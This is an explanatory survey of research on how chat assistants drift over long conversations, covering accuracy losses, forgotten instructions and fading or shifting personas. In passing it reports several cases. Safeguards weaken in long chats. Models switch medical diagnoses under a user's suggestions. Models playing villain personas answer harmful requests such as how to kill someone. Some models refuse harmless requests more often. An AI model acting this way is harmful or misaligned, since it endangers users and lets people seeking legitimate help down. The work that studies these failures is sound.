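# Why assistant behaviour drifts over long conversations, and what imitation learning theory predicts

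## What is drift, and what does imitation learning have to do with it?

Drift is a change in an assistant's behaviour that develops over a conversation without anyone asking for it. Assistants here are chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, each built on a large language model, a neural network that predicts text. In a long conversation, an assistant may make mistakes it would not have made at the start, stop following an instruction it followed earlier, or take on a different manner and different apparent values. In August 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, a company spokesperson acknowledged to Gizmodo that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions".

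Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system to copy demonstrations, such as examples of driving. One of its best-known results is that when a learner has seen only an expert's demonstrations, its total error can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the number of steps. Language models learn largely by copying human text, so researchers often use this result to explain drift. Whether it applies depends on how a model produces a conversation and how developers train it.

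### How a chat model produces a conversation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a reply, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, and it repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a chat as a script in which the user's message appears under the user's label and the model continues the dialogue under the label "Assistant".

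A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. The context is all the text the model reads before writing its next reply. It usually starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever deploys the assistant. The rest consists of the user's messages, the assistant's earlier replies and the output of any tools. The model has no other record of the conversation. (Servers store intermediate results to save computation, but the effect is the same as rereading the context from the top.) Each reply therefore becomes part of the input to every later reply.

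Training usually runs in stages, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, sets out with their objectives. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Formally, developers adjust the parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right],$$

the expected log-probability of each token $x_t$ given the real tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of objective to curated examples of instructions and good responses, and counts only the response tokens. In reinforcement learning the model writes responses of its own, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a second model that has learned human preferences. It can also come from a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check on an answer, which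 is the variety that Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, covers.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the expert is the policy the learner is supposed to copy. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's actions, using recordings of the expert alone. Supervised fine-tuning fits that definition exactly. Pre-training fits it formally, with the writers of the text as experts, although hardly any of them were demonstrating how to be an assistant. Reinforcement learning does not fit. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods by where their contexts come from, which is the expert's behaviour in supervised fine-tuning and the model's own behaviour in reinforcement learning.

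So a current assistant is a behaviour clone that has then had another kind of training. How much that training helps in a long conversation presumably depends on what it covers. Reinforcement learning on single questions exposes the model to its own partial answers, but never to the thirtieth turn of a conversation in which it wrote half the earlier turns.

### Three things called drift

Falling accuracy is the easiest kind of drift to measure. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns, which is called a sharded conversation. One instruction was a school problem about a boy making snowballs. The first message asks how long he needs to get ready, and later ones add how many he makes an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. All 15 models did worse this way than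 when they got the whole instruction at once. The paper reports that models tend to fill the gaps with assumptions in early turns, offer a full solution too soon and then rely on it.

In another kind of drift, the assistant gradually stops following earlier instructions. For example, an operator asks for formal English in three bullet points, but by the eighth turn the assistant is writing chatty paragraphs. An assistant can drift this way without writing anything false. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) calls this context drift and defines it as a gradual divergence of the model's outputs from behaviour consistent with the original goal. One example in the paper is a summariser that slowly loses the tone the user requested.

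Another kind of drift is a change of persona, the stable character, values and manner that an assistant shows, whether trained as its default or assigned by a prompt. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the default persona as one character that developers select from the many a model learns to imitate in pre-training, and acknowledges that even the people shaping this character do not fully know who it is. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models moved markedly away from the default in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, but only slightly in coding and writing. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial persona drift in some models during very long coding sessions, so the subject of a conversation does not reliably predict drift.

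The literature does not separate the different kinds of drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines persona drift as progressive divergence from an assigned role, but supports the idea with studies of forgotten instructions. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, use the same term for movement away from the personality that the provider specified. Both cite the same experiment, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) found drift within eight rounds of conversation. The categories do overlap, since an assistant that loses a role assigned by the system prompt is also disobeying an instruction. But an assistant can also get a calculation wrong while staying in character, or drift into mysticism while still calculating correctly. There is no strong reason to expect one cause for all of these failures, so an explanation that works for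 accuracy needs separate evidence before it is applied to persona.

### Two effects that resemble drift

Some of the decline people notice in long conversations comes from the length of the input alone. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and inserted filler between the facts and the question. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers masked the filler so that only the distance between facts and question remained. The effect varied across models (with blank filler, GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points on any task, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 on one), and these models are now old. But misleading users or earlier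 replies can't explain the drops, because the tests included neither. Anyone who finds lower scores at turn 30 therefore needs to compare them with scores on a single prompt of the same length before calling the difference drift.

The other lookalike is a user who reveals needs late. If someone asks for "a good laptop" and mentions only in the fourth message that it must run on a boat, the first recommendation was a guess, and a poor guess is no sign that the assistant has changed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that this accounts for the losses in sharded conversations. They split the probability of a response $R$ given the context $C$ according to what the user might intend, $I$:

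$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C).$$

The first factor is the ability to carry out a known intention, and the second is the ability to infer that intention. On their account, the first barely changes, but the second gets worse because the user has left things out, and a larger model cannot recover the missing information.

That is right about the early turns. It is harder to apply to the last one, because the sharded conversations of Laban and Hayashi always end with enough information in the context to solve the task. They also gave the model all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list, so if a model succeeds there and fails over several turns, the rewording can't explain the failure. Liu and colleagues reply that the simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption, and the model takes the user's next fragment as confirmation of it. But the wrong assumption is then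 in the context and does harm even after the facts have arrived, so the user's late disclosure is how drift starts rather than an alternative explanation to drift.

### The conversation as an imitation problem

To apply imitation learning theory, we have to specify what counts as the state, the action and the theory's other elements. Driving is the usual example.

| Imitation learning | Learning to drive from recordings | A conversation |
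|---|---|---|
| State | The view of the road | The context |
| Action | A movement of the wheel | A token, or a whole reply |
| Policy | The rule from view to steering | The model, choosing its next token or reply |
| Expert | The human driver | The writers of the training data |
| Horizon | The number of steering decisions | The number of tokens, or of turns |

Imitation learning theory applies to language models directly, not just by analogy. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), a theoretical paper on imitation learning, treats text generation as one of its applications. Li and colleagues define the state of a multi-turn agent as the initial prompt plus all earlier actions and everything the environment returned. In a chat, the environment is mostly the user.

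A conversation with ten replies of 300 tokens each has a horizon of 10 if a step is a reply, or 3,000 if a step is a token. If replies keep the same length, doubling the conversation doubles both counts, so a quadratic law would predict four times the loss either way. However, the choice of step changes the error rate to use in the calculation, because the rate per token is very different from the rate per reply.

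The idea of an expert fits language models less closely. For fine-tuning data, the expert may be a group of paid writers or, as is common for software agents, a stronger model. For pre-training, it is everyone who wrote anything in the corpus. The theory also measures loss against what the expert would have done. That is clear enough for an arithmetic problem, but much less clear for how an assistant should behave at turn 200, where there may be no recording of any expert.

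An invented conversation shows how drift could start. A user asks how much paint a 30-metre-long fence will need but doesn't give its height. The assistant guesses two metres, gets 60 square metres and, at 10 square metres a litre, recommends 6 litres. The user adds that the fence needs two coats, and the assistant doubles the figure to 12. The user then says the fence is 1.5 metres high, which makes 45 square metres a coat and 9 litres in all, but the assistant answers that 12 litres will be plenty. When the user asks for the cost at 15 euros a litre, the assistant says 180 euros instead of 135.

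In the first reply, the assistant guessed a fact that the user revealed only later. The last reply may be an example of drift, because the context now contains every fact needed for the calculation, and most current models would get it right if all of those facts came in one message. Between the two replies, the assistant's own figure of 60 square metres entered the context and stayed there.

Now consider the example conversations from which the model learned. Their writers would mostly have asked for the height, or redone the sum on hearing it. Contexts in which the assistant's side contains an unsupported figure, left standing after the user has contradicted it, are probably scarce in such data. Behaviour cloning chooses the policy $\pi_\theta$ that minimises

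$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_e},\; a_e \sim \pi_e(\cdot \mid s)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a_e \mid s)\right],$$

where $a_e$ is the expert's action in state $s$ and $d_{\pi_e}$ is the distribution of states that the expert $\pi_e$ gets into. In use, the states come from $d_{\pi_\theta}$, the distribution that the model's own behaviour brings about. The difference between the two distributions is covariate shift. In the fence conversation it enters with the first guess, and from the second turn on, every context carries it. The model has had little training on what to write there, so another error becomes more likely, and that error joins the context too. Errors that breed errors in this way make the loss grow faster than the number of steps, which is what compounding error means.

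There is some direct evidence that the student's contexts diverge from the expert's in this way. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained small models to fix software bugs by copying a stronger one. They point out that the shift can arise both in the code the agent is editing and in the agent's own earlier words, since the model takes both as input. When they turned whole sessions into vectors and compared student with expert, the shift grew as the session went on. This does not show that the divergence causes the failures, and a small model that has just been trained to copy a teacher is closer to the textbook case of imitation learning than a commercial assistant that has also had a great deal of reinforcement learning.

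The fence conversation can also be explained without a gap in the model's training. A document that gives an area as 60 square metres usually keeps using that figure, so a model that predicts text well could do the same. Other explanations don't involve the model's replies. The system prompt may lose influence as more text follows it, or the user may steer the conversation somewhere unusual. An unusual conversation does depart from the training data, but here the user causes the departure, whereas the imitation learning result describes departures caused by the learner's own actions.

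The quadratic argument is still the standard one. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training web-browsing agents, uses it to explain why errors compound once a model conditions on its own output. But Foster and colleagues dispute that errors have to grow quadratically when behaviour cloning uses the loss that language models are trained with, and Dongre and colleagues measured drift that levelled off, when on the usual view it should have kept growing. It is therefore unclear whether compounding imitation error causes drift. If it does, the harm should accelerate as conversations get longer, replacing the assistant's earlier replies with an expert's should remove most of it, and training on the model's own conversations should help more than adding further demonstrations.

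## Do models make more mistakes when a task is spread over many turns?

Models are much less accurate when a task is spread over many turns, but most of the drop appears as soon as the task takes two or three turns instead of one. Researchers know much less about accuracy at turn 50. The main evidence comes from sharded conversations, which split a test question with a known answer across several messages. Researchers can then compare how the same model does on the same problem in one message and in several.

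### How the sharded test works

Laban and Hayashi took instructions from existing benchmarks for six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of about 20 documents. A language model split each instruction into pieces and reworded them, and the researchers checked every result by hand and edited it where necessary. The first piece had to state the overall request, the later pieces had to work in any order, and together the pieces had to contain all the original information. This gave 90 to 120 instructions per task.

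Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. At each turn it read the conversation so far and revealed at most one piece, choosing whichever fitted best. If the assistant asked how many snowballs the boy wanted, for example, the simulated user could answer with that number. Nobody told the assistant that the request was incomplete. A program scored each full answer the assistant gave, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. The assistant got credit for its best attempt, an advantage over the single-message version, where it had only one. Laban and Hayashi also read several hundred of the conversations and found errors by the simulated user or the scoring components in fewer than 5%, and errors that hurt the assistant in fewer than 2%.

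Splitting an instruction over several turns cut the average score across 15 models by 39% compared with giving it all at once. GPT-4.1, for instance, fell from 93 to 46 out of 100 on database queries and from 92 to 71 on maths. Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

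Rewording explains little of this loss. In the control, where models got all the reworded pieces as one bulleted list, scores averaged 95.1% of those for the original instruction, although the figure was only 86 to 92% for the smallest models. Unlike in the control, the assistant in a sharded conversation answers before it has all the facts, its answers stay in the context, and the context is longer. Comparing the two doesn't show which of these differences lowers scores.

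In a smaller experiment, researchers took 31 instructions that divided naturally into eight pieces and regrouped the pieces into two to eight messages, keeping the problem the same. They measured the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction. For GPT-4o, the gap was 19 points with everything in one message, 49 with two messages and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 32 points with one message to 45 with two and 65 with three, then stayed between 53 and 59. Much of the increase therefore came early, and GPT-4o-mini's gap did not widen further after the third message. The researchers caution that these instructions were harder than average, which may have made the first increase unusually steep.

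### Aptitude and reliability

That gap between good and bad runs is half of a distinction that Laban and Hayashi use to interpret all their results. They ran each instruction $N = 10$ times in each format, which gives scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$ between 0 and 100, and defined average performance $P$, aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S) - \mathrm{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

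Aptitude is the score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between the scores in a good run and a bad one, both averaged over many instructions. Aptitude was 16% lower in the sharded conversation than with the single message, and unreliability was 112% higher. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, the good-run score fell from 83 to 71 and the bad-run score from 70 to 20.

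The researchers conclude that models mostly become less reliable, and only slightly less able. This is easy to overinterpret, because four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers. On those tasks, a model that succeeds in two to eight of its ten runs gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If it goes from ten successes to three, its measured aptitude does not fall. The results do show that models in sharded conversations can still solve many of the problems some of the time, so they have not lost the ability. Randomness in word choice does not fully explain the variation either. At temperature zero, where a model always takes the most probable token, unreliability in sharded conversations was still about 30. The researchers attribute this to small early differences that make conversations diverge.

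### Newer models

These were models from 2024 and early 2025. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later repeated the test on newer models, and the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. Python improved the most, with some models losing only 10 to 20%. The problem persisted into the second half of 2026. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports losses on the same six tasks from .137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to .224 (Qwen3-14B) on a scale from 0 to 1.

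In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) studied users who change their requests as well as add details. They took an ordinary test problem and worked backwards to invent a conversation leading up to it. The user might first ask about New York and then change it to Brooklyn, or look for a restaurant and then switch to booking a table. The conversation always ends at the original problem, so the original answer key still works. The table gives the percentage of problems that GPT 5.5 solved when each kind of change happened twice.

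| What the user did | School maths | Database queries | Search | Fixing software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Added details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Changed details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switched task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Did all three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

When the user added details in later messages, GPT 5.5's maths score fell by only three points. This test was easier than most sharded conversations, with just two additions after the opening message, but it suggests that a strong model can now use facts that arrive late in simple problems. In search, adding details the same way lowered the score by 19 points. Differences of a few points mean little here, especially in bug fixing, which had only 50 problems, each worth two points.

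In maths and database queries, switching tasks lowered performance more than any other change. Part of the reason is that models lose track of what the user is asking for, so they may reason well about the wrong question. When Tack and colleagues had GPT 5.1 state the user's current request after each turn, it was right 98% of the time after the user had added two details, but 82% after the user had switched tasks twice.

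Some of the most extreme scores in the same experiment resulted from its limit of 100 tool calls per turn. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 solved 56 to 84% of the bug-fixing problems when given a single message, but all three scored zero when the user's request kept changing. The researchers report that several models, including GPT 5.1, reached the limit, mostly by searching through files. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84% under the same conditions. A model that scores zero this way has wasted its tool calls, which matters to anyone paying for it, but the score is a poor estimate of how many bugs it could have fixed.

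### Medical questions and a user who keeps suggesting answers

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, spread the possible answers, rather than the question, over several turns. They tested 17 models on two sets of medical exam questions and one set of real clinical cases. Each model first chose between the correct answer and one wrong one. The user then suggested the other wrong answers, one per turn, and each time the model could keep its answer or switch. For comparison, each model also got the usual multiple-choice question with all the options together.

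Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four or five, and every model did better on that isolated choice. Over the whole conversation, however, 14 of the 17 models fell below their ordinary multiple-choice score on the US licensing exam questions (MedQA) and on the clinical cases, and 16 did on the Indian entrance exam questions. This loss, which the researchers call the conversation tax, averaged 16.4 percentage points on MedQA.

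Models lost more points when the right response was to reject every diagnosis the user proposed. In this version, the researchers removed the correct answer from the list, so the model should have kept abstaining by choosing "None of the above". The average loss on MedQA was 32.4 points. On the clinical cases, GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points when it had to stick with a correct answer, but 29.5 when it had to keep abstaining.

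A model can reasonably give up an abstention when someone suggests the right diagnosis. To test whether models could distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, Guo and colleagues let them abstain once, then suggested either the correct diagnosis or a wrong one. Models switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, up to half the time. The researchers call this blind switching. It is worrying for medical use because the model's switch gives a patient almost no evidence that the new diagnosis is right.

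The conversation tax doesn't show that one mistake leads to another, though. The researchers' score, $C_T$, is the share of questions on which a model has given the right response at every turn so far. Write $h_t$ for the fraction of the questions still in play that the model gets wrong at turn $t$. The score is then

$$C_T = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T).$$

The conversation ends at the first wrong switch and counts as a failure. Suppose $h_t$ is 5% at every turn, no matter what came before. Then $C_T = 0.95^T$, which is 81% after four turns, even though the model is no worse at the fourth turn than at the first. The total loss grows slightly more slowly than the number of turns, so this isn't compounding error in the imitation learning sense.

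The test also measures how easily a user can talk a model out of an answer, which varies widely between models. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) asked models "Are you sure?" after they answered school maths questions. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98 to 99% of their correct answers, but a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept only 57%. The Llama model was also much better at correcting its wrong answers, while GPT-4o kept more than 70% of its own. Because a model that rarely changes its answers keeps wrong ones as well as right ones, a test in which every suggestion is wrong shows only the benefit of firmness.

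### Obeying an instruction for 50 turns

Tests of instruction-following run for longer, because it is easy to check each reply against an instruction such as "use bullet points". Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, wrote conversations of up to 50 turns around 28 such instructions and had four older open models write the last reply. In one experiment, the prewritten replies followed the instruction until five turns before the end, where the researchers inserted one that broke it. The model then wrote the remaining replies. With Gemma 2 27B, compliance with style instructions fell from 84% in 10-turn conversations to 9% at 25 turns and 2% at 50. For the other instructions, most of which ban a word or a letter, it fell only from 65% to 58%, perhaps because a reply can avoid a banned word or letter by chance. The smaller Gemma 7B started at 55% overall and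 did not decline.

The content of the earlier replies mattered more than how often the user gave the instruction. If all of those replies had broken it, the models usually did too. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested 13 models on instructions that conflicted with up to 50 earlier replies, and found that average obedience ranged from 1% to 99%, depending on the model. The researchers planted the earlier replies in both experiments, so the results measure how strongly a model copies its apparent past behaviour, not how often it would have started disobeying by itself.

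*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) let models write all 50 replies. It combined instructions from real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", with everyday questions from invented users, and tested 11 models. With a single instruction in the first turn, accuracy fell by 26% on average by the last turn. It fell by 38% with three instructions from the start, and by 63% when the three were given one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% in the easier versions of the test, but 25% with three instructions at once and 40% when they were given separately. Another model judged the replies, and a check found that it wrongly failed about one in nine of those that followed the instructions. That kind of error lowers scores throughout the conversation, so it would not by itself produce a decline.

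The 63% partly reflects the growing number of instructions, because a reply counts as correct only if it obeys every instruction in force, and there was one at the beginning and three at the end. But once all three had arrived, models did worse than those given three at the start, so spreading instructions over several turns also lowers accuracy. The growing number of constraints probably explains more of the result in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), where gpt-oss-120b's accuracy dropped from 93% at the first turn to 40% at the tenth as constraints accumulated. If each turn added one constraint and the model had an independent 93% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten 48% of the time.

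### Is it the turns or the length?

In one version of the experiment by Canaverde and colleagues, the user replaced the instruction every five or ten turns. Each time, average accuracy returned to roughly its first-turn level, even at turn 41, with the whole conversation still in context. So a long context does not stop a model from following a new instruction. Accuracy falls as the instruction gets further back in the conversation, or as replies that broke it accumulate. Length may still play some part, since accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports a similar result for requirements that accumulate, where repeating them at the end of the prompt often brings compliance back to 90–100%.

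Length alone hurts some models. Du and colleagues' experiments with filler text showed this for older models at about 30,000 tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compares early-2026 models on a retrieval test that hides eight similar items in a very long text and asks for a particular one. At about a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. These scores are for a single length, so they don't show how much worse each model did than on a short text, and finding an item is only one part of using it. But they do show that a model that accepts a million tokens may not use them reliably.

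The conversations in the sharded test were far shorter, all within 20,000 tokens and most within 8,000. Robinette and colleagues' 50-turn conversations averaged under 5,000. Length is unlikely to explain most of the losses at that scale, particularly as Li, Li and colleagues found that replacing a model's earlier replies with filler helped just as much when the filler was as long as the original text. Length could easily matter more in a coding session of several hundred thousand tokens.

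### Real users and longer conversations

Simulated users make these comparisons possible, but they could bias the results in either direction. A real person might notice a wrong assumption and correct it, which the simulated user in a sharded conversation never does. But real people also change their minds, leave out essential facts and give up. Laban and Hayashi think their figures are probably underestimates, because their conversations always end with enough information to solve the problem. The results for GPT 5.5 partly support this, because its performance in maths drops more when the user switches tasks than when the user only adds details. All six of their tasks are analytical, so the losses may not be the same in other kinds of work, such as fiction writing.

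*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) describes an audit of 1,875 user conversations returned as failures from a large Chinese chatbot. In 1,354 of them the model had made a substantive error, and 47.5% of those errors depended on earlier turns, such as forgetting a constraint or using a value the user had later changed. Most of the others were hallucinations, tool failures, gaps in knowledge or wrong refusals. So the failures that researchers provoke in simulations also happen to ordinary users. But the sample includes only conversations returned as failures, so it can't show how often these errors happen or whether they become more common later in a conversation.

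A bigger gap is that the accuracy tests are short. Sharded instructions usually have three to five pieces, and the conversations with changing requests stop at seven turns. The tests that reach 50 turns measure whether models obey instructions, mostly about format and style. The accuracy tests therefore can't show whether a model that copes with the first few turns goes on coping, or whether its accuracy starts to fall again much later.

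Models solve fewer problems when the facts arrive in pieces, and many gradually stop obeying an instruction that nobody repeats. Both declines are well established. The first remains after controlling for wording and has appeared in several generations of models, though its size depends heavily on the task. The second varies more between models. Much of the drop in the steepest curves comes from test designs that add requirements as the conversation proceeds, count one slip as permanent failure, or cut off a model that has used too many tools, so those curves should not count as evidence that errors compound.

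## Does an assistant keep its persona in a long conversation?

Assistants often lose a persona assigned by a prompt and return to their default manner as the conversation grows. The default persona can change too, although the size of that change depends on the model and on how researchers measure it. Papers often call both changes persona drift, but the first is a return to trained behaviour despite the prompt's instructions, while the second is a move away from trained behaviour under the influence of the conversation. A remedy that pulls a model back towards its default would therefore help with the second but make an assigned persona fade faster.

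### Assigned personas fade

Kenneth Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, gave two copies of the same chatbot different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" and an instruction to be very happy, and let them talk for eight turns. At each turn they also asked one chatbot a test question in place of its partner's message, and scored the answer with a short program. They asked the happy chatbot to describe its most disappointing experience. For the French prompt, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. Across 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, the tested chatbot followed its own prompt less closely over the eight turns and gradually began to follow its partner's as well.

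This is better evidence about instructions than about character. Only one of the five categories of system prompt described a character, while the others covered answer formats, multiple-choice answers, languages and facts to remember. The researchers may agree, since they changed the paper's title from *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*.

Pairing two chatbots also adds a problem that an ordinary chat may not have. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026; not the Laban behind the sharded test) simulated clients talking to advisers and found that a chatbot sometimes starts to mirror its partner, which they call echoing. When they relabelled the history to show each model which lines were its own and which were its partner's, human checkers no longer found any echoing, and the clients' answers about themselves drifted less. So some of the drift in these experiments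 probably comes from models mixing up the two speakers.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by fixing the user's messages in advance. Seven models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 turns. Half of the conversations were interviews, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" The other half used requests that real users had sent to chatbots, such as one for a shortbread recipe. As a baseline, each model also had both kinds of conversation without a persona.

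A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 5 on whether it matched the character's background and style, and whether it avoided slips such as mentioning that it was a language model. The researchers also cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions at each, to see how the answers changed with the preceding conversation. The questions included a personality interview, questions about the character's life, general instructions, and harmful and harmless requests. One of the researchers rated 250 answers by hand, and agreement with the judge was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

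All three scores fell over the conversation, and they fell further when the user asked for help with tasks. On the personality interview, models moved away from the character's profile and towards the profile they have without a persona, and their vocabulary shifted the same way. At the start, a typical word for Gemini as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, was "Magnificent", while the baseline tended to write "As an AI". Software that searches for such distinguishing words found 41% fewer differences between persona and baseline at the end than at the start. The conversations still fit within the models' context windows, since the longest had 110,000 tokens and the model that wrote it accepts 262,000. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost a measurable amount.

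The difference between interviews and tasks remained when the researchers controlled for the number of tokens. One likely reason is that an interview question makes the model speak as the character, which adds another example of the role to the context. The model can give a shortbread recipe without playing HAL 9000, and each plain answer adds an example of the default assistant instead.

The covariate shift account of drift does not fit fading well. It predicts worse behaviour in contexts unlike the training data, but when a persona fades, the model moves towards the behaviour that its training made most common. A conversation in which the model starts as HAL 9000 and ends as a helpful recipe writer is unusual, yet the model responds by acting more normally.

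Losing the persona also made the models safer in this test. At the start, models playing a character answered more harmful requests than the same models without one, but their refusals of such requests rose towards that baseline in both kinds of conversation. As Lestat, for example, Gemma 3 27B at first gave a real answer when asked how to kill someone painfully, but it refused after 102 turns of interview. In the interviews, models also refused harmless requests more often, such as one about how to stage a massacre for a TV show. The safety gain depends on the default being safer than the character, and several of these characters are villains. If an operator's persona adds protections, as a tutor for young children might, the same fading would remove them.

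Assistants also depart from working roles. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) covers 449 sessions with voice assistants for older adults, each with a set purpose such as a check-in or a memory exercise. The assistants departed from their role in 160 of the sessions and in about one in ten of their replies. In five of the six types of session, departures were rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle of the conversation. A minority of sessions accounted for much of the total. Most departures were from the assistant's function or its boundaries, so they provide little evidence about character.

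### The default persona in long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* is the most extensive test of the default persona. It draws on 57 long work sessions, mostly programming, from volunteers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. In the main experiment, 23 models from ten organisations read text taken from up to 12 points in a single Claude Code session of 1,242 turns. At each point, the researchers asked an unrelated question, such as the model's favourite programming language, on a copy of the session so that the answer could not influence later measurements. A model that would disclaim any preference in a fresh chat might pick Python during the long session and explain why.

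Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as judge and scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the manner of a default assistant. For comparison, every model also answered the same questions after meaningless filler with the same number of characters and the same turn structure. If $\bar J_p$ is the average score on question $p$ and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of questions, the drift gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\left[\bar J_p^{\,\text{filler}} - \bar J_p^{\,\text{session}}\right].$$

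A positive gap means the coding session moved the model further from the assistant's usual manner than filler of the same length did.

The gap was at least 0.30 points for 17 of the 23 models. Among models tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Unlike Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 showed almost no gap, so models from the same company can differ greatly. Whether a model reasons before answering didn't predict the gap. Newer models varied just as much in a September 2026 extension, where Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none. These figures come from five questions about the model as a programmer, and nearly all models had smaller gaps on the full set of 25. On purely factual questions, the gap was close to zero for nearly every model.

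Not all of this clearly counts as a persona slipping. When asked directly what they were, models still answered almost entirely as assistants, so the change affected their tone and willingness to state preferences more than their declared identity. Naming a favourite language is also harmless. In the more practical test, models were told to output one command with no introduction or formatting. After the coding session, the four Anthropic models in the main comparison broke this rule more often, and several models from other companies obeyed it but wrote far longer answers. Newer models in the larger set of sessions often followed strict formats almost perfectly. When the task was to continue the coding work, having the session in context improved the models' tool calls, which the researchers attribute to the useful task information it contained.

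The most important limitation is that a Claude agent wrote the assistant's side of the session, which GPT or Mistral models then continued as though the replies were their own. The researchers state that drift in a model's own sessions remains untested for all 23 models. The main result therefore can't support the imitation learning explanation, which concerns a learner's own actions. It shows that a long stretch of another model's work can change how a model presents itself.

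In the larger set of sessions, the persona probably did not wear away gradually. The gap was already there at the first measurement, a tenth of the way into a session, and then shrank slightly. Most measurements used a fixed-size excerpt, but giving models the untruncated text produced the same pattern. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects changed the answers about as much as the real history did. Models seem to adapt their manner to the kind of text they are reading, and a coding session contains plenty of it early on.

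That would also explain why compaction, which replaces an old part of the context with a summary, changed the gap so little. Across 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, within the margin of 0.08 that the researchers had decided in advance to count as no meaningful effect. After compaction, the context still contains a summary of coding work, and the agent soon adds more coding work to it.

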